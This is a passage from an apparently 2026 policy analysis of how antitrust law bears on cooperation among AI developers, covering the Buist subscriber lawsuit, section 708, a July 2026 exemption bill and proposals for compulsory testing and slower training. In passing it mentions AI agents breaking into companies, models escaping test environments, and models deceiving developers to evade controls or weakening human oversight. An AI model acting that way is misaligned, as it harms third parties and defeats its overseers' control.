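Judge Amit Mehta made a similar distinction when he dismissed claims against Google by Chegg, an education company, and Penske Media, a publisher. Search Engine Journal's *Judge Acknowledges Publisher Harm But Dismisses Google Antitrust Claims* reports that the plaintiffs said they let Google copy their pages in exchange for search traffic. Mehta replied that "an expectation is not an agreement". Those claims concerned Google's dealings with its suppliers, not a conspiracy among competitors, so the ruling is only a rough guide to Buist.

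The plaintiffs' second difficulty is proving injury. To win damages, subscribers must show that the loss of competition made them pay more or receive less. They say a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions, but they would have to show how much better the models would otherwise have been. OpenAI had already paused training on its own after the July break-in, and a delay that a company chose alone does not count. The plaintiffs also sued only six days after the alleged agreement, which left almost no time for a loss to occur. An injunction is easier to justify on this point because it requires only a threatened loss, though the plaintiffs must still prove the agreement.

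By early December the reported rulings had dealt only with procedure, not with whether the four companies made an agreement. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and to invoke arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the dispute. Koenig (2026), in *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*, reported on 27 October that the plaintiffs opposed both moves. Mathur-Ashton (2026), in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, reported on 16 November that the judge had then refused to let the company split off.

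Arbitration matters because consumer contracts often require each customer to bring a claim alone, and few people would do that over part of a monthly subscription. But a claim that avoids arbitration can still fail. *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* (Dreid, 2026) reported that in September another federal judge in California refused to send ChatGPT users' lawsuit against Microsoft to arbitration but threw out their antitrust claim.

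### What courts would condemn and what lawyers avoid

Courts would probably find it illegal for the leading developers to sign a promise not to train or release better models for a year. Developers can probably warn each other about a new way around safeguards, test a competitor's published model, or jointly ask for legislation without violating antitrust law. Most of the uncertainty is about arrangements in between, such as a shared safety standard that delays some models or an auditor whose findings affect several companies.

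A company's lawyers have to consider the cost of being sued as well as the chance of losing. Suppose an illegal agreement cost 20 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year. They would lose $480 million in total, so treble damages would be $1.44 billion, and a court could make any one of the companies pay all of it. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* reports that Anthropic's planned share offering could value the company at $1.4 trillion. The damages would be only about a tenth of one percent of that.

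Damages alone may therefore not explain much of the largest companies' caution. A lawsuit also brings burdens that are harder to insure against, because it can force a company to hand over internal messages about unreleased models and can occupy its executives for years. The Justice Department can also bring criminal charges under section 1, which carry up to ten years in prison for individuals, though it normally reserves them for plain cases of price-fixing and similar conduct.

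Felstead argues that this uncertainty discourages safety cooperation that a court might well allow. The effect is plausible but hard to measure, because a meeting that lawyers cancelled leaves no public record. The uncertainty has not stopped all cooperation. The Frontier Model Forum's members share warnings, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, and Altman said he would not wait for an exemption. A company that does not want to slow down can also use antitrust law as an excuse, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether its legal worry was sincere.

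Buist could make lawyers more cautious even if the plaintiffs lose. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that he knew coordination was risky. If courts accept that reasoning, companies will avoid raising legal doubts in public, and officials will find it harder to see which kinds of cooperation need protection.

Tom's Guide reports that on 12 November four non-profit groups asked a California state court to stop OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI from developing or releasing new models. The groups sued under the state's unfair competition law and say that the companies endanger the public. An agreement among the five companies to stop might be a conspiracy under antitrust law, but obeying a court order to stop would not be.

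Lenient federal enforcement would not remove the risk, because a decision by the Justice Department or the FTC not to sue does not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. After the Justice Department approved the merger of the phone companies T-Mobile and Sprint in 2019, a group of states continued their own lawsuit to block it. The states lost in 2020, but the companies still had to go through a trial. Private plaintiffs generally have four years to claim damages, so if AI developers agreed to a pause in late 2026, their subscribers could still sue after the administration that tolerated it had left office.

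## How could the government make safety cooperation lawful?

Neither federal enforcers nor the president can waive the antitrust claims of customers or states, so only a statute can protect developers from those claims. Congress has already passed some laws that could help, and in July 2026 four members introduced a bill written for AI. Federal agencies can offer weaker assurances on their own authority.

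### Letters and guidelines from the enforcers

The narrowest assurance is a business review letter. Companies describe a joint plan to the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, which tells them whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter covers only that plan, and the division can change its mind. But the division states in its rules that it has never brought criminal charges after clearing a plan that the companies had fully and truthfully disclosed. Customers can still sue over a cleared plan.

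These reviews often take months, according to Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which is too slow for a warning about a flaw that attackers are already exploiting. But early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the department and the FTC promised to answer urgent public-health requests within seven days. Companies could also ask once for clearance of a standing arrangement instead of seeking a letter for each warning. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the department could invite AI developers to make such requests.

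Guidelines cover a whole class of conduct, and companies do not have to apply for them. In 2000 the Justice Department and the FTC issued joint guidelines on collaborations between competitors. These set out "safety zones", conditions under which the agencies would not normally object. One zone covered collaborations whose members together held no more than 20 percent of the market. Another covered research projects that had at least three comparable, independent competitors. Neither applied to agreements that are illegal under the per se rule.

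Those zones would have done little for a project that included all the leading AI developers. Together, the developers probably hold far more than 20 percent of the market, and few comparable rivals would remain outside the project. Even the 25 percent limit that one research group proposed for new guidelines would probably be too low to help them.

The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. As chairman, he joined the Justice Department in opening an inquiry into replacements in February 2026. The public comment period closed in May, but the agencies had issued nothing by July, according to aicentral. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reported that Stanley Woodward, head of the Antitrust Division, said in September that the administration was considering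 extending its older cybersecurity guidance to AI.

Guidelines do not bind private plaintiffs, though a judge may find them persuasive, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The guidelines also depend on who is in office. Gail Slater led the Antitrust Division until February 2026, Omeed Assefi then ran it as acting head, and Woodward was in charge by September. President Trump had meanwhile nominated a fourth person, Adam Candeub, according to Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026). A company planning a multiyear safety project cannot be sure the next head will share the current one's view.

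### The research law and the Defense Production Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already limits what private plaintiffs can win. Congress passed the first version in 1984, after businesses complained that the threat of antitrust suits was holding back joint research. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages, not treble damages. In the earlier example of 20 million subscribers who each lost $24, the maximum would fall from $1.44 billion to $480 million. The law also applies to claims under similar state laws.

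Members can get this protection quickly because they do not need anyone's approval. It covers experiments, testing and the exchange of research information. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* concludes that developers could probably use it to design and run joint attempts to break a model's safeguards.

But the law excludes agreements that restrict what members supply to customers, and most that restrict their other research. A coordinated pause would restrict both. Felstead proposes that Congress amend the law to allow limits on output when a specific danger appears, through a transparent, temporary process open to review.

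The law also protects only ventures based on a contract. A Just Security article describes this as a serious obstacle, because researchers who find an urgent problem need to call their counterparts without first drafting an agreement. This is true for companies that have had no previous contact, but companies that expect to work together can sign a standing contract in advance, as the members of the Frontier Model Forum did in 2025 when they agreed to share information.

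Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers broader protection but requires much more from the government. The Act dates from 1950 and is better known for letting presidents direct industrial production. Section 708 instead lets competitors make voluntary agreements that support national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. An agreement goes through these steps:

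1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to national defence or preparations for it.
2. An official whom the president has authorised sets rules for the process and invites companies to develop an agreement. Officials chair the meetings, and the Justice Department and the FTC take part.
3. The attorney general must find that no agreement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the same purpose.
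4. The companies carry out the agreement under federal supervision and keep records. It expires after five years unless officials renew it.

A company that follows the agreement and the rules has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including claims by private plaintiffs. It loses the defence if the plaintiff shows that the company acted in order to violate antitrust law.

Section 708 is in force and, unlike most of the Act's other powers, does not lapse if Congress fails to renew it. Trump used it in June 2026 so that munitions makers could discuss shortages and production problems with the Pentagon and one another. Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry* reported that this step took nine months to prepare. According to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*, the president's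 memo authorised the defence secretary to use the section, so companies still had to negotiate the agreement. In 2020 the federal emergency agency, FEMA, took about five months to arrange an agreement on distributing medical supplies.

AI developers could probably use section 708 to work together on defending computer networks against AI-assisted attacks, because the link to national defence is clear. A joint slowdown would be harder to justify under a law that presidents have mostly used to increase or direct supplies. The law's wording does not rule it out, but a president would have to find that slower American development helps national defence, and Trump has argued the opposite.

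### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies once raised similar worries about sharing warnings of cyberattacks. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC acknowledged that lawyers had advised some companies against exchanging such information with competitors. The agencies said in a policy statement that antitrust law should not prevent legitimate sharing. Their reassurance covered technical information, such as the signs of an attack and ways to block it, but not exchanges about prices, output or business plans.

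The statement could not protect companies from private suits, and some uncertainty remained. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. Under this law, private organisations do not violate antitrust law when, for cybersecurity purposes, they exchange information about cyber threats and defences or help one another deal with a threat. Just Security suggests that the law may not have changed much about what companies could lawfully do. It mainly helped by letting a company's lawyers approve a warning without analysing each case.

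Whether the 2015 law already covers AI safety information depends on the danger involved. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that the law protects some research sharing between developers, while Just Security says it does not cover the current risks. The law protects information about ways to defeat a computer system's security, so it should cover a flaw that lets an intruder steal model weights. It is a poor fit for a jailbreak that makes a model explain how to grow a dangerous virus, because such a jailbreak does not threaten a computer system.

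The precedent is also weaker for agreements on pacing than for sharing warnings. Companies can exchange warnings and still compete for the same customers, but an agreement on a release date ends the competition among AI developers to release first.

### What the July 2026 bill would allow

On 23 July 2026, Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a bill that would protect both warnings and coordinated delays. Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides, also from opposite parties, are its sponsors in the House. Schiff and Banks, in *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, list six risks that companies could work together to reduce:

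- China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies, develops or uses AI in a way that significantly threatens national security.
- AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to threaten security or public health.
- AI substantially reduces people's ability to monitor, control or shut it down.
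- AI improves itself or other AI in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of these harms.
- AI is open to unauthorised access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The fourth risk resembles the July break-in, and the fifth is close to Amodei's fear about recursive self-improvement.

The bill has two kinds of protection. The first lets companies exchange information or help one another investigate, test for or reduce a listed risk. A company that receives information must use it only for that purpose and have reasonable internal controls to prevent other uses. For example, researchers who test a competitor's unreleased model could not pass what they learn to their own product team.

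The second lets companies agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. Before they start, they must send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the specific risk and the scope of the limit. They do not need permission or a reply. The bill sets no maximum length for a delay.

Both protections apply only if companies act for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a listed risk. Only an insubstantial part of the action may have another purpose. If a subscriber sues, the companies must prove that they met this test and acted in good faith. If they can't, ordinary antitrust law applies, including treble damages.

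That burden of proof is the bill's main safeguard, but it is also the main reason the bill would be less reassuring to companies. Suppose three companies limit training after one of their models escapes its test environment. The limit also saves each of them money and keeps a fourth company waiting, so it can't overtake them. The plaintiff would ask for internal messages to show that executives wanted those advantages. The companies might win, but only after the kind of lawsuit they hoped the bill would prevent.

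The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement if the companies cannot prove their purpose. A court could also stop a sincere agreement if the attorney general shows that it would probably increase the listed risks overall. A pause that let Chinese developers take the lead might meet that test.

The bill says that its protection for sharing information does not permit price-fixing, dividing markets or boycotts, but it does not repeat those limits for coordinated delays. The exclusive-purpose test would probably catch most abuses, but repeating the limits would make that certain.

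The bill uses the 2015 Act's definition of antitrust law, so it would also apply to state antitrust laws that are consistent with federal law. It would not clearly block a claim under a state consumer protection law.

Congress had not passed the exemption by early December. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one point secured a narrow version in the annual defence policy bill. Negotiators were still working on that bill on 1 December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). If the exemption does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, and Whitesides helps lead a new House group on AI safety.

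### Three cases under each tool

The table applies the tools to three kinds of cooperation. In the first, a company warns its competitors about a newly found way around a model's safeguards. In the second, two companies test a model that one of them has not released. In the third, the leading developers agree to limit the computing power each uses for training.

| Tool | Warning about a new flaw | Joint test of an unreleased model | Cap on training compute |
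|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Too slow for one warning, but could clear a standing arrangement | Good fit, without protection from private suits | Clearance unlikely |
| Agency guidelines | The 2014 statement covers technical cyber threats, and new guidelines could add others | Could promise to apply the rule of reason | Could describe the legal risk but not remove it |
| Research law of 1984 | Helps if the companies already have a research contract | Strong fit: rule of reason and, after notice, actual damages only | Almost certainly excluded |
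| Section 708 | Protected once an agreement exists, which takes months | Possible if officials link the test to national defence | Possible in theory, never tried |
| Cybersecurity law of 2015 | Protected if the flaw threatens a computer system | Protected only for work on such threats | Not covered |
| July 2026 bill | Protected if the flaw involves a listed risk | Protected if the companies control how they use the results | Protected after notice, if the companies can prove their purpose |

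Developers could already do much of the first two by signing a research contract, notifying the agencies and asking the Justice Department to review the plan. Only section 708 and the July bill could protect a compute cap from private suits, and using section 708 would require a president who wanted the cap.

Even under the July bill, companies would have to design a cap carefully. A promise to train more slowly so that safety research can catch up might be too general, because the notice must name a specific risk. A cap that applied only to systems able to improve other AI without human help would be easier to defend, but it would cover less of what Amodei wants to slow down.

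### Do developers need an exemption?

In 2024, Anthropic asked regulators only for guidance on which kinds of safety cooperation existing law allows. According to Miller (2026), by September 2026 Amodei was asking for a waiver to let competitors discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

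Current and former enforcers were doubtful about an antitrust exemption. Ferguson said that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted a barrier against competitors. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under Biden, wrote that existing laws deal with dangerous or untested products and contain no exception for AI. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under Biden, said that companies do not need to coordinate to make safe products, and that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because antitrust law does not forbid it.

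Woodward was more open to discussion. On 17 September he said that any frontier developer with a concern "would get a meeting", but that none had asked for one. This is hard to reconcile with Law360's report, unless the companies had approached other officials. If uncertainty about federal enforcement were their main problem, a meeting would have been an obvious first step. However, Woodward could not have protected them from private plaintiffs, and four subscribers sued the next day.

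The best evidence that antitrust fears have affected safety work concerns distillation, in which a company trains its model on the outputs of a competitor's model. American developers accuse Chinese companies of doing this on a large scale. Each developer sees only part of the activity, so to detect it they would need to compare suspicious accounts and patterns of use. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, testified that antitrust concerns had made its members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they had not discussed how to stop it.

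Other evidence suggests that the law has not blocked this work entirely. In April Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together against Chinese copying. Semafor asked Assefi about the report in *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). He said that his division monitored such matters and was open to "creative solutions", but he neither approved the work nor objected to it, which gave lawyers no certainty. People who advised the bill's sponsors wrote the Just Security article, which makes the fullest case that fear of antitrust law prevents cooperation.

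Much of the dispute comes from failing to distinguish exchanging warnings from agreeing on speed or release dates. Kanter is probably right that companies can already lawfully exchange warnings, and clear guidelines would reassure many of their lawyers. But his argument does not help companies that want to make such agreements.

Just Security gives an example that does not involve a general slowdown, in which several companies would like to give the government more than 30 days to test each new model, but none wants to wait while its rivals sell theirs. An agreement to wait together would help the testers, but a court might rule it illegal because it would delay products. Without a statute, companies cannot be confident that such an agreement is lawful, whatever they think of Amodei's larger plan.

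### Would an exemption protect the leading companies?

Ferguson objects that the companies asking for an exemption have the most to gain from less competition. If the leading companies used a pause or a safety test to hold back a smaller rival, the delay would harm customers, and an antitrust court couldn't help those customers unless they first defeated the exemption.

Financial ties between the companies strengthen this concern. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI and Amazon has a large stake in Anthropic, as aicentral points out. An investor that also builds models may have less reason to resist a slowdown that protects its investment. In April an article in ProMarket, a publication on competition policy, argued that even Project Glasswing might violate the Sherman Act. It noted that AI companies had exaggerated security risks before to justify restricting access to their models.

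An exemption could also help smaller developers. SpaceXAI and start-ups are outside the Frontier Model Forum, and start-ups are less able to pay lawyers to review each exchange with a competitor. The July bill would protect companies of any size. But it would not require the leading companies to share their warnings with smaller ones or include them in discussions, so small companies might still have no one to cooperate with.

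Supporters reply that Congress can attach safeguards. Section 708 already has most of the usual ones, while the July bill relies mainly on its narrow purpose.

| Safeguard | Section 708 | July 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Officials present | Officials chair meetings, and antitrust enforcers help supervise | Not required |
| Records | Transcripts and documents that enforcers can inspect | A notice before a delay, which the public cannot see |
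| Open membership | Public notice of meetings and a chance to comment, but no general right to join | Open to any company in law, but no right to join a particular agreement |
| Narrow purpose | National defence, with no less harmful way to achieve it | Six listed risks, with the burden of proof on the companies |
| Expiry | Each agreement after five years unless renewed | None |

These safeguards have drawbacks, because officials cannot attend every conversation between researchers and a public record of a newly found flaw would help attackers. It would make sense to require fewer safeguards for warnings than for limits on training or release. Congress could let researchers share a warning immediately and keep a confidential record of it. For a joint delay, Congress could require that officials attend the meetings, that any developer who accepts the terms can join, and that the participants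 publish the delay's length and scope.

Independent evaluators could address part of the incumbency problem. If an outside evaluator decided whether a model had the dangerous ability, the leading companies could not trigger a pause just by saying they were worried. The July bill would let companies involve an evaluator but would not require them to.

An expiry date would make Congress check whether the protection had done more for safety than for the companies' profits. But the protection could lapse if Congress didn't renew it in time. The cybersecurity law, which had a ten-year limit, lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown, according to *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December* (The IT Nerd, 2026). Congress has since extended it only for short periods, most recently to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing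 Law Extension* reported in November that the House had voted to extend it to 2035 but that the Senate had not begun debating its own version of the defence bill. If an AI exemption lapsed during a joint pause, the companies would have to abandon the pause or continue it without protection. Congress could avoid this by keeping agreements already under way protected until a fixed end date.

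## What powers would the government need to require coordination?

An antitrust exemption would let developers cooperate but not require them to. To compel a company, a president needs authority from the Constitution or a statute. The Supreme Court applied that rule in Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer (1952), when it blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Existing statutes let officials demand information from AI developers, cut off their foreign users and refuse to buy from them. None clearly lets officials station inspectors inside a company, ban it from selling a model to Americans or limit its training of models.

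### The powers a president already has

The Defense Production Act gives the president wide authority over private industry for national defence. According to the legal publication Lawfare, Joe Biden's 2023 executive order used the act to make AI companies report on their training, safety tests and model weights. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order gave officials no power to stop a model's release, and Donald Trump later cancelled it.

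In February 2026, after Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened a more forceful use of the Act. According to The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, he warned that the Act would let the government compel Anthropic to supply its technology on the Pentagon's terms. Whether the Act gives the government that power depends on what it orders. An order to sell the military an existing product would resemble the orders for steel and tanks that Congress had in mind in 1950, but an order to retrain Claude without its safeguards would demand a product that Anthropic does not make. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them, and the latest extension reported in Lawfare ran only to September 2026.

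Export controls have had more effect on AI models. The Commerce Department based its June directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. This law lets the department send a company a private letter, which officials call an "is informed" letter, telling it that it needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security says the department has regularly sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. An essay in the Harvard Law Review says the letter to Anthropic also cited a provision for interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

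The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The department let some vetted users return to Mythos 5 on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic negotiated and never challenged the directive in court, but Legion, a legal technology company whose Canadian staff lost access, sued.

The directive had several weak points. Export rules exempt software that is already widely available, which the Harvard essay considers a plausible defence for Anthropic. It is also unclear what Anthropic exports when a customer abroad receives a model's answers but no copy of the model. Most importantly, the controls restrict foreigners' access, and Americans lost Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not tell which users were foreign. According to HSF Kramer, Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect nationality data. If the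 company can now identify foreign users, a second, similar directive might not affect American customers.

Emergency economic powers are less useful. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Biden relied on it in his 2023 order directing the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who train powerful models. But Lawfare dismisses the law as a basis for mandatory vetting of models. An American company that trains a model at home and sells it to Americans has no obvious foreign party to its transactions, and the law also exempts informational materials.

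The government has more freedom as a customer. On 3 March 2026, after talks with Anthropic failed, Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two procurement laws, so that the department could bar contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. According to HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California ruled in August that the first designation was invalid and that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. On 25 September, however, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

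Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the California court required evidence under the first law that the supplier meant harm, while the D.C. Circuit found no such requirement in the second. It was enough that Hegseth could reasonably fear that Claude would refuse a task during a military operation and that people would die as a result. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to reconsider. Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026) reports that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse.

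Officials could encourage caution through procurement, for example by buying only from developers that report incidents. A company willing to lose federal business could ignore that condition. In the Anthropic case, however, the government punished a company for keeping restrictions on its own product. Seventeen former national security officials told the D.C. Circuit that the ruling could discourage developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*.

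### How courts could narrow these powers

A president might try to interpret one of these laws broadly enough to require testing or limit training. Judges would probably apply the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political importance. In West Virginia v. EPA (2022), the Supreme Court used the doctrine to reject a climate rule that the Environmental Protection Agency had based on a rarely used part of an old statute. A cap on AI training under a law from 1950 would be open to the same objection.

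The Court has also read emergency powers narrowly. In Learning Resources v. Trump (2026), it held that the 1977 emergency law did not authorise the president to impose tariffs. Only three of the six justices in the majority relied on the major questions doctrine, so it is unclear how far the doctrine restricts a president acting on foreign affairs or security.

Agencies have also lost an advantage in court. For 40 years, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo (2024), holding that judges must decide for themselves what a statute means. Congress can still give an agency discretion, but only by law. If it wants an agency to decide which abilities make a model dangerous, it should write that into the statute explicitly.

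The government may fare better in court in national security cases. Steptoe reports that the D.C. Circuit resolved ambiguities in the procurement law in the government's favour because of security concerns. Congress has also exempted most export-control decisions from the usual judicial review of agency action. A president's order on foreign access or military supply is therefore more likely to survive in court than a general rule on product safety. This gives officials a reason to present safety measures as security measures, even when the danger is an accident at an American company.

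The First Amendment could limit even a clear statute. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a case about export controls on encryption, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code as speech. Courts have not settled whether it also protects model weights, which people don't write and can't read. If it does, the government would need a strong justification to ban publishing them, and an open model would be harder to restrict than a service that a company runs on its own computers.

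Reporting duties raise a smaller speech problem. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies explain how they define and handle hate speech and other disputed content. Courts more readily accept duties to report facts, such as that an AI agent broke into another company's computers. A duty to publish an opinion on the chance of human extinction would be easier to challenge.

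### Five powers tested against existing law

| What officials want to do | Closest existing power | Is a new statute needed? |
|---|---|---|
| Require incident reports | Defense Production Act | Not for a temporary demand, but yes for a lasting duty |
| Require tests before release | Defense Production Act, for results that a company already has | Yes |
| Station inspectors in a company | Defense Production Act, for particular inspections | Yes |
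| Block a release | Export controls, for foreign users | Yes, to stop sales to Americans |
| Limit training | None that is clear | Yes |

Incident reports are the easiest thing for a president to require without Congress. The Defense Production Act lets the government demand reports and records needed to administer it, so a president could revive the 2023 reporting requirement and extend it to incidents. The next president could cancel it just as easily. A 2022 law directs CISA to collect reports of serious cyber incidents from operators of critical infrastructure, but it covers attacks on the operators' own systems. It would fit poorly if a developer's model deceived the developer's staff or attacked someone else.

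Officials can already buy access to a public model and test it like any other customer. They need the developer's consent to test an unreleased model or one with reduced safeguards, because no existing law clearly requires developers to provide either. Demanding existing test results would also not help if a company had chosen not to run the test.

The Defense Production Act allows inspections of premises, but only to administer the Act. A permanent team with access to staff and internal messages would go much further, and would raise a question under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In Marshall v. Barlow's (1978), the Supreme Court held that federal workplace inspectors need a warrant if the owner refuses them entry. The Court has allowed exceptions for closely regulated industries such as mining, where a statute sets out what inspectors may do. Congress would have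 to write similar rules for AI.

Limits on training have the weakest legal basis. The Defense Production Act lets a president allocate materials and facilities, and a lawyer might argue that this includes computing power. But Congress granted that power to direct scarce goods towards defence. Using it to keep American companies from developing a technology the military wants would serve almost the opposite purpose.

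### Whom a new law would cover

The most detailed proposal by a developer is the Advanced AI Framework, which Anthropic (2026) published in June. It would cover a company that trains a model with more than 10²⁵ operations, provided that its annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or its annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. It addresses four dangers: biological weapons, hacking, loss of control, and automated AI research that makes any of the other three worse.

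A critic quoted by Hot Air, a conservative site hostile to Anthropic, objects that current frontier models use about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times Anthropic's threshold. California and New York set theirs at 10²⁶. Anthropic's lower threshold would cover many ordinary models, but the financial test would still exempt small companies. The objection is stronger for a mid-sized company that spends heavily on research but trains models well behind the leaders.

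Anthropic's definition of an incident may be too narrow. A developer would have 15 days to report that someone had stolen a model's weights, that a catastrophic risk had caused harm, that an out-of-control model had killed or injured someone, or that a model had used deception to evade its developer's controls in a way that greatly increased the danger. OpenAI's agents broke into at least two companies in July, but nobody reported a death, an injury or stolen weights. Unless the agents had also used that kind of deception against OpenAI, the company might not have had to report the break-ins.

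Under the framework, each developer would have to publish a risk report at least every six months. Within six months of the law's passage, it would also have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the full report and publish a review. To stop companies from choosing lenient evaluators, a government agency could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones in the most serious cases. This would address part of the objection to today's embedded evaluators, whom the companies choose themselves.

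Amodei went further on 30 November, when he outlined five principles for a federal law. Companies would have to assess risks before they train a frontier model or use it internally, not only before they sell it. Government agencies or licensed private testers would carry out compulsory tests. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators, who could be government employees. The last two principles would limit how quickly companies use new models to build better ones and how capable a model may become before its safeguards are ready.

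Mowshowitz supports compulsory risk reports but doubts that a legislator could write a requirement that xAI or Meta would find hard to satisfy on paper. The same problem arises with any company that follows the letter of the law but not its purpose. Superficial compliance is harder when an evaluator can check the evidence behind the report.

### Who could stop a model, and who could overrule them

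In the essay accompanying Anthropic's June framework, Amodei based his approach on aviation regulation because a regulator can ground unsafe aircraft. Under the framework, an agency could fine a developer, bar it from releasing more models or, in extreme cases, restrict models already in use. Fines would increase with repeated violations and with the company's worldwide revenue.

The framework lists several ways to keep officials from abusing these powers, and Congress could combine them. Congress could make the agency ask a court for each penalty, with temporary orders for emergencies. It could also forbid the agency to act on its own opinion of a model's danger. The agency could then intervene only if a developer had skipped a required step, the evaluation was inadequate, or the developer's or evaluator's findings showed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency would also have to treat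 equally capable models alike, and companies could appeal through a fast court process.

The second safeguard would give the evaluator great influence. If officials believed that a model could help build a pathogen, but the developer and a qualified evaluator both called the risk small, the agency could not block the model, however good its own evidence was. But an agency free to act on its own judgement could punish a company that had displeased the president. Anthropic has reason to worry about that after its dispute with the Pentagon, as does any company that might disagree with a future administration.

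Amodei's November outline would give officials more discretion. According to Hot Air's summary, a qualified agency, such as CAISI, could set capability thresholds and the safety measures a model must have before crossing them. The agency could block the training or use of a model that lacked those measures, even if the model posed no imminent risk. The outline provides for "a defined administrative process" but leaves legislators to write most of the rules for that process. The agency would also need far more money than CAISI has now.

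OpenAI called for mandatory national safety rules on 9 September, Reuters reported. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* describes Amodei's proposal as more detailed and more explicit about limits than those from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. The companies may therefore all want federal rules but disagree about whether officials should be able to stop a training run.

### Three ways to slow training by law

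One method is to restrict which models a company may use in its own research. Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model can help improve its successors. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier.

Suppose a company finishes training a model on 1 March. If Amodei's waiting period starts that day, the company could use the model to build the next one from 30 April or 30 May. Under the other rule, it would have to wait until 1 December. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a voluntary trial of 14 days, which would let it use the model from 15 March. As one would expect from the payoff table, Anthropic will accept a shorter wait alone (14 days) than it wants for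 everyone (60 to 90 days).

A waiting period would be hard to enforce because inspectors would have to decide whether an engineer who asks a new model to fix a program is doing AI research. Exceptions for safety work, which both proposals consider, would make that judgment harder. Companies could also keep training large models with older tools, so the rule would slow progress most if new models were making a big difference to research.

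A second method is to set how each company divides its computing power. The AI Futures Project suggests that a company use at least 70 percent of it to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research whose results it publishes. A company with 100,000 chips would then have at most 5,000 left for making its models more capable. Compulsory publication discourages cheating, because a company that secretly worked on better models and called it safety research would have to share its discoveries with competitors. But companies might leave their most realistic safety experiments out of the published share, because publishing them could reveal how their models work. The project would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent and raise it if the research proved useful.

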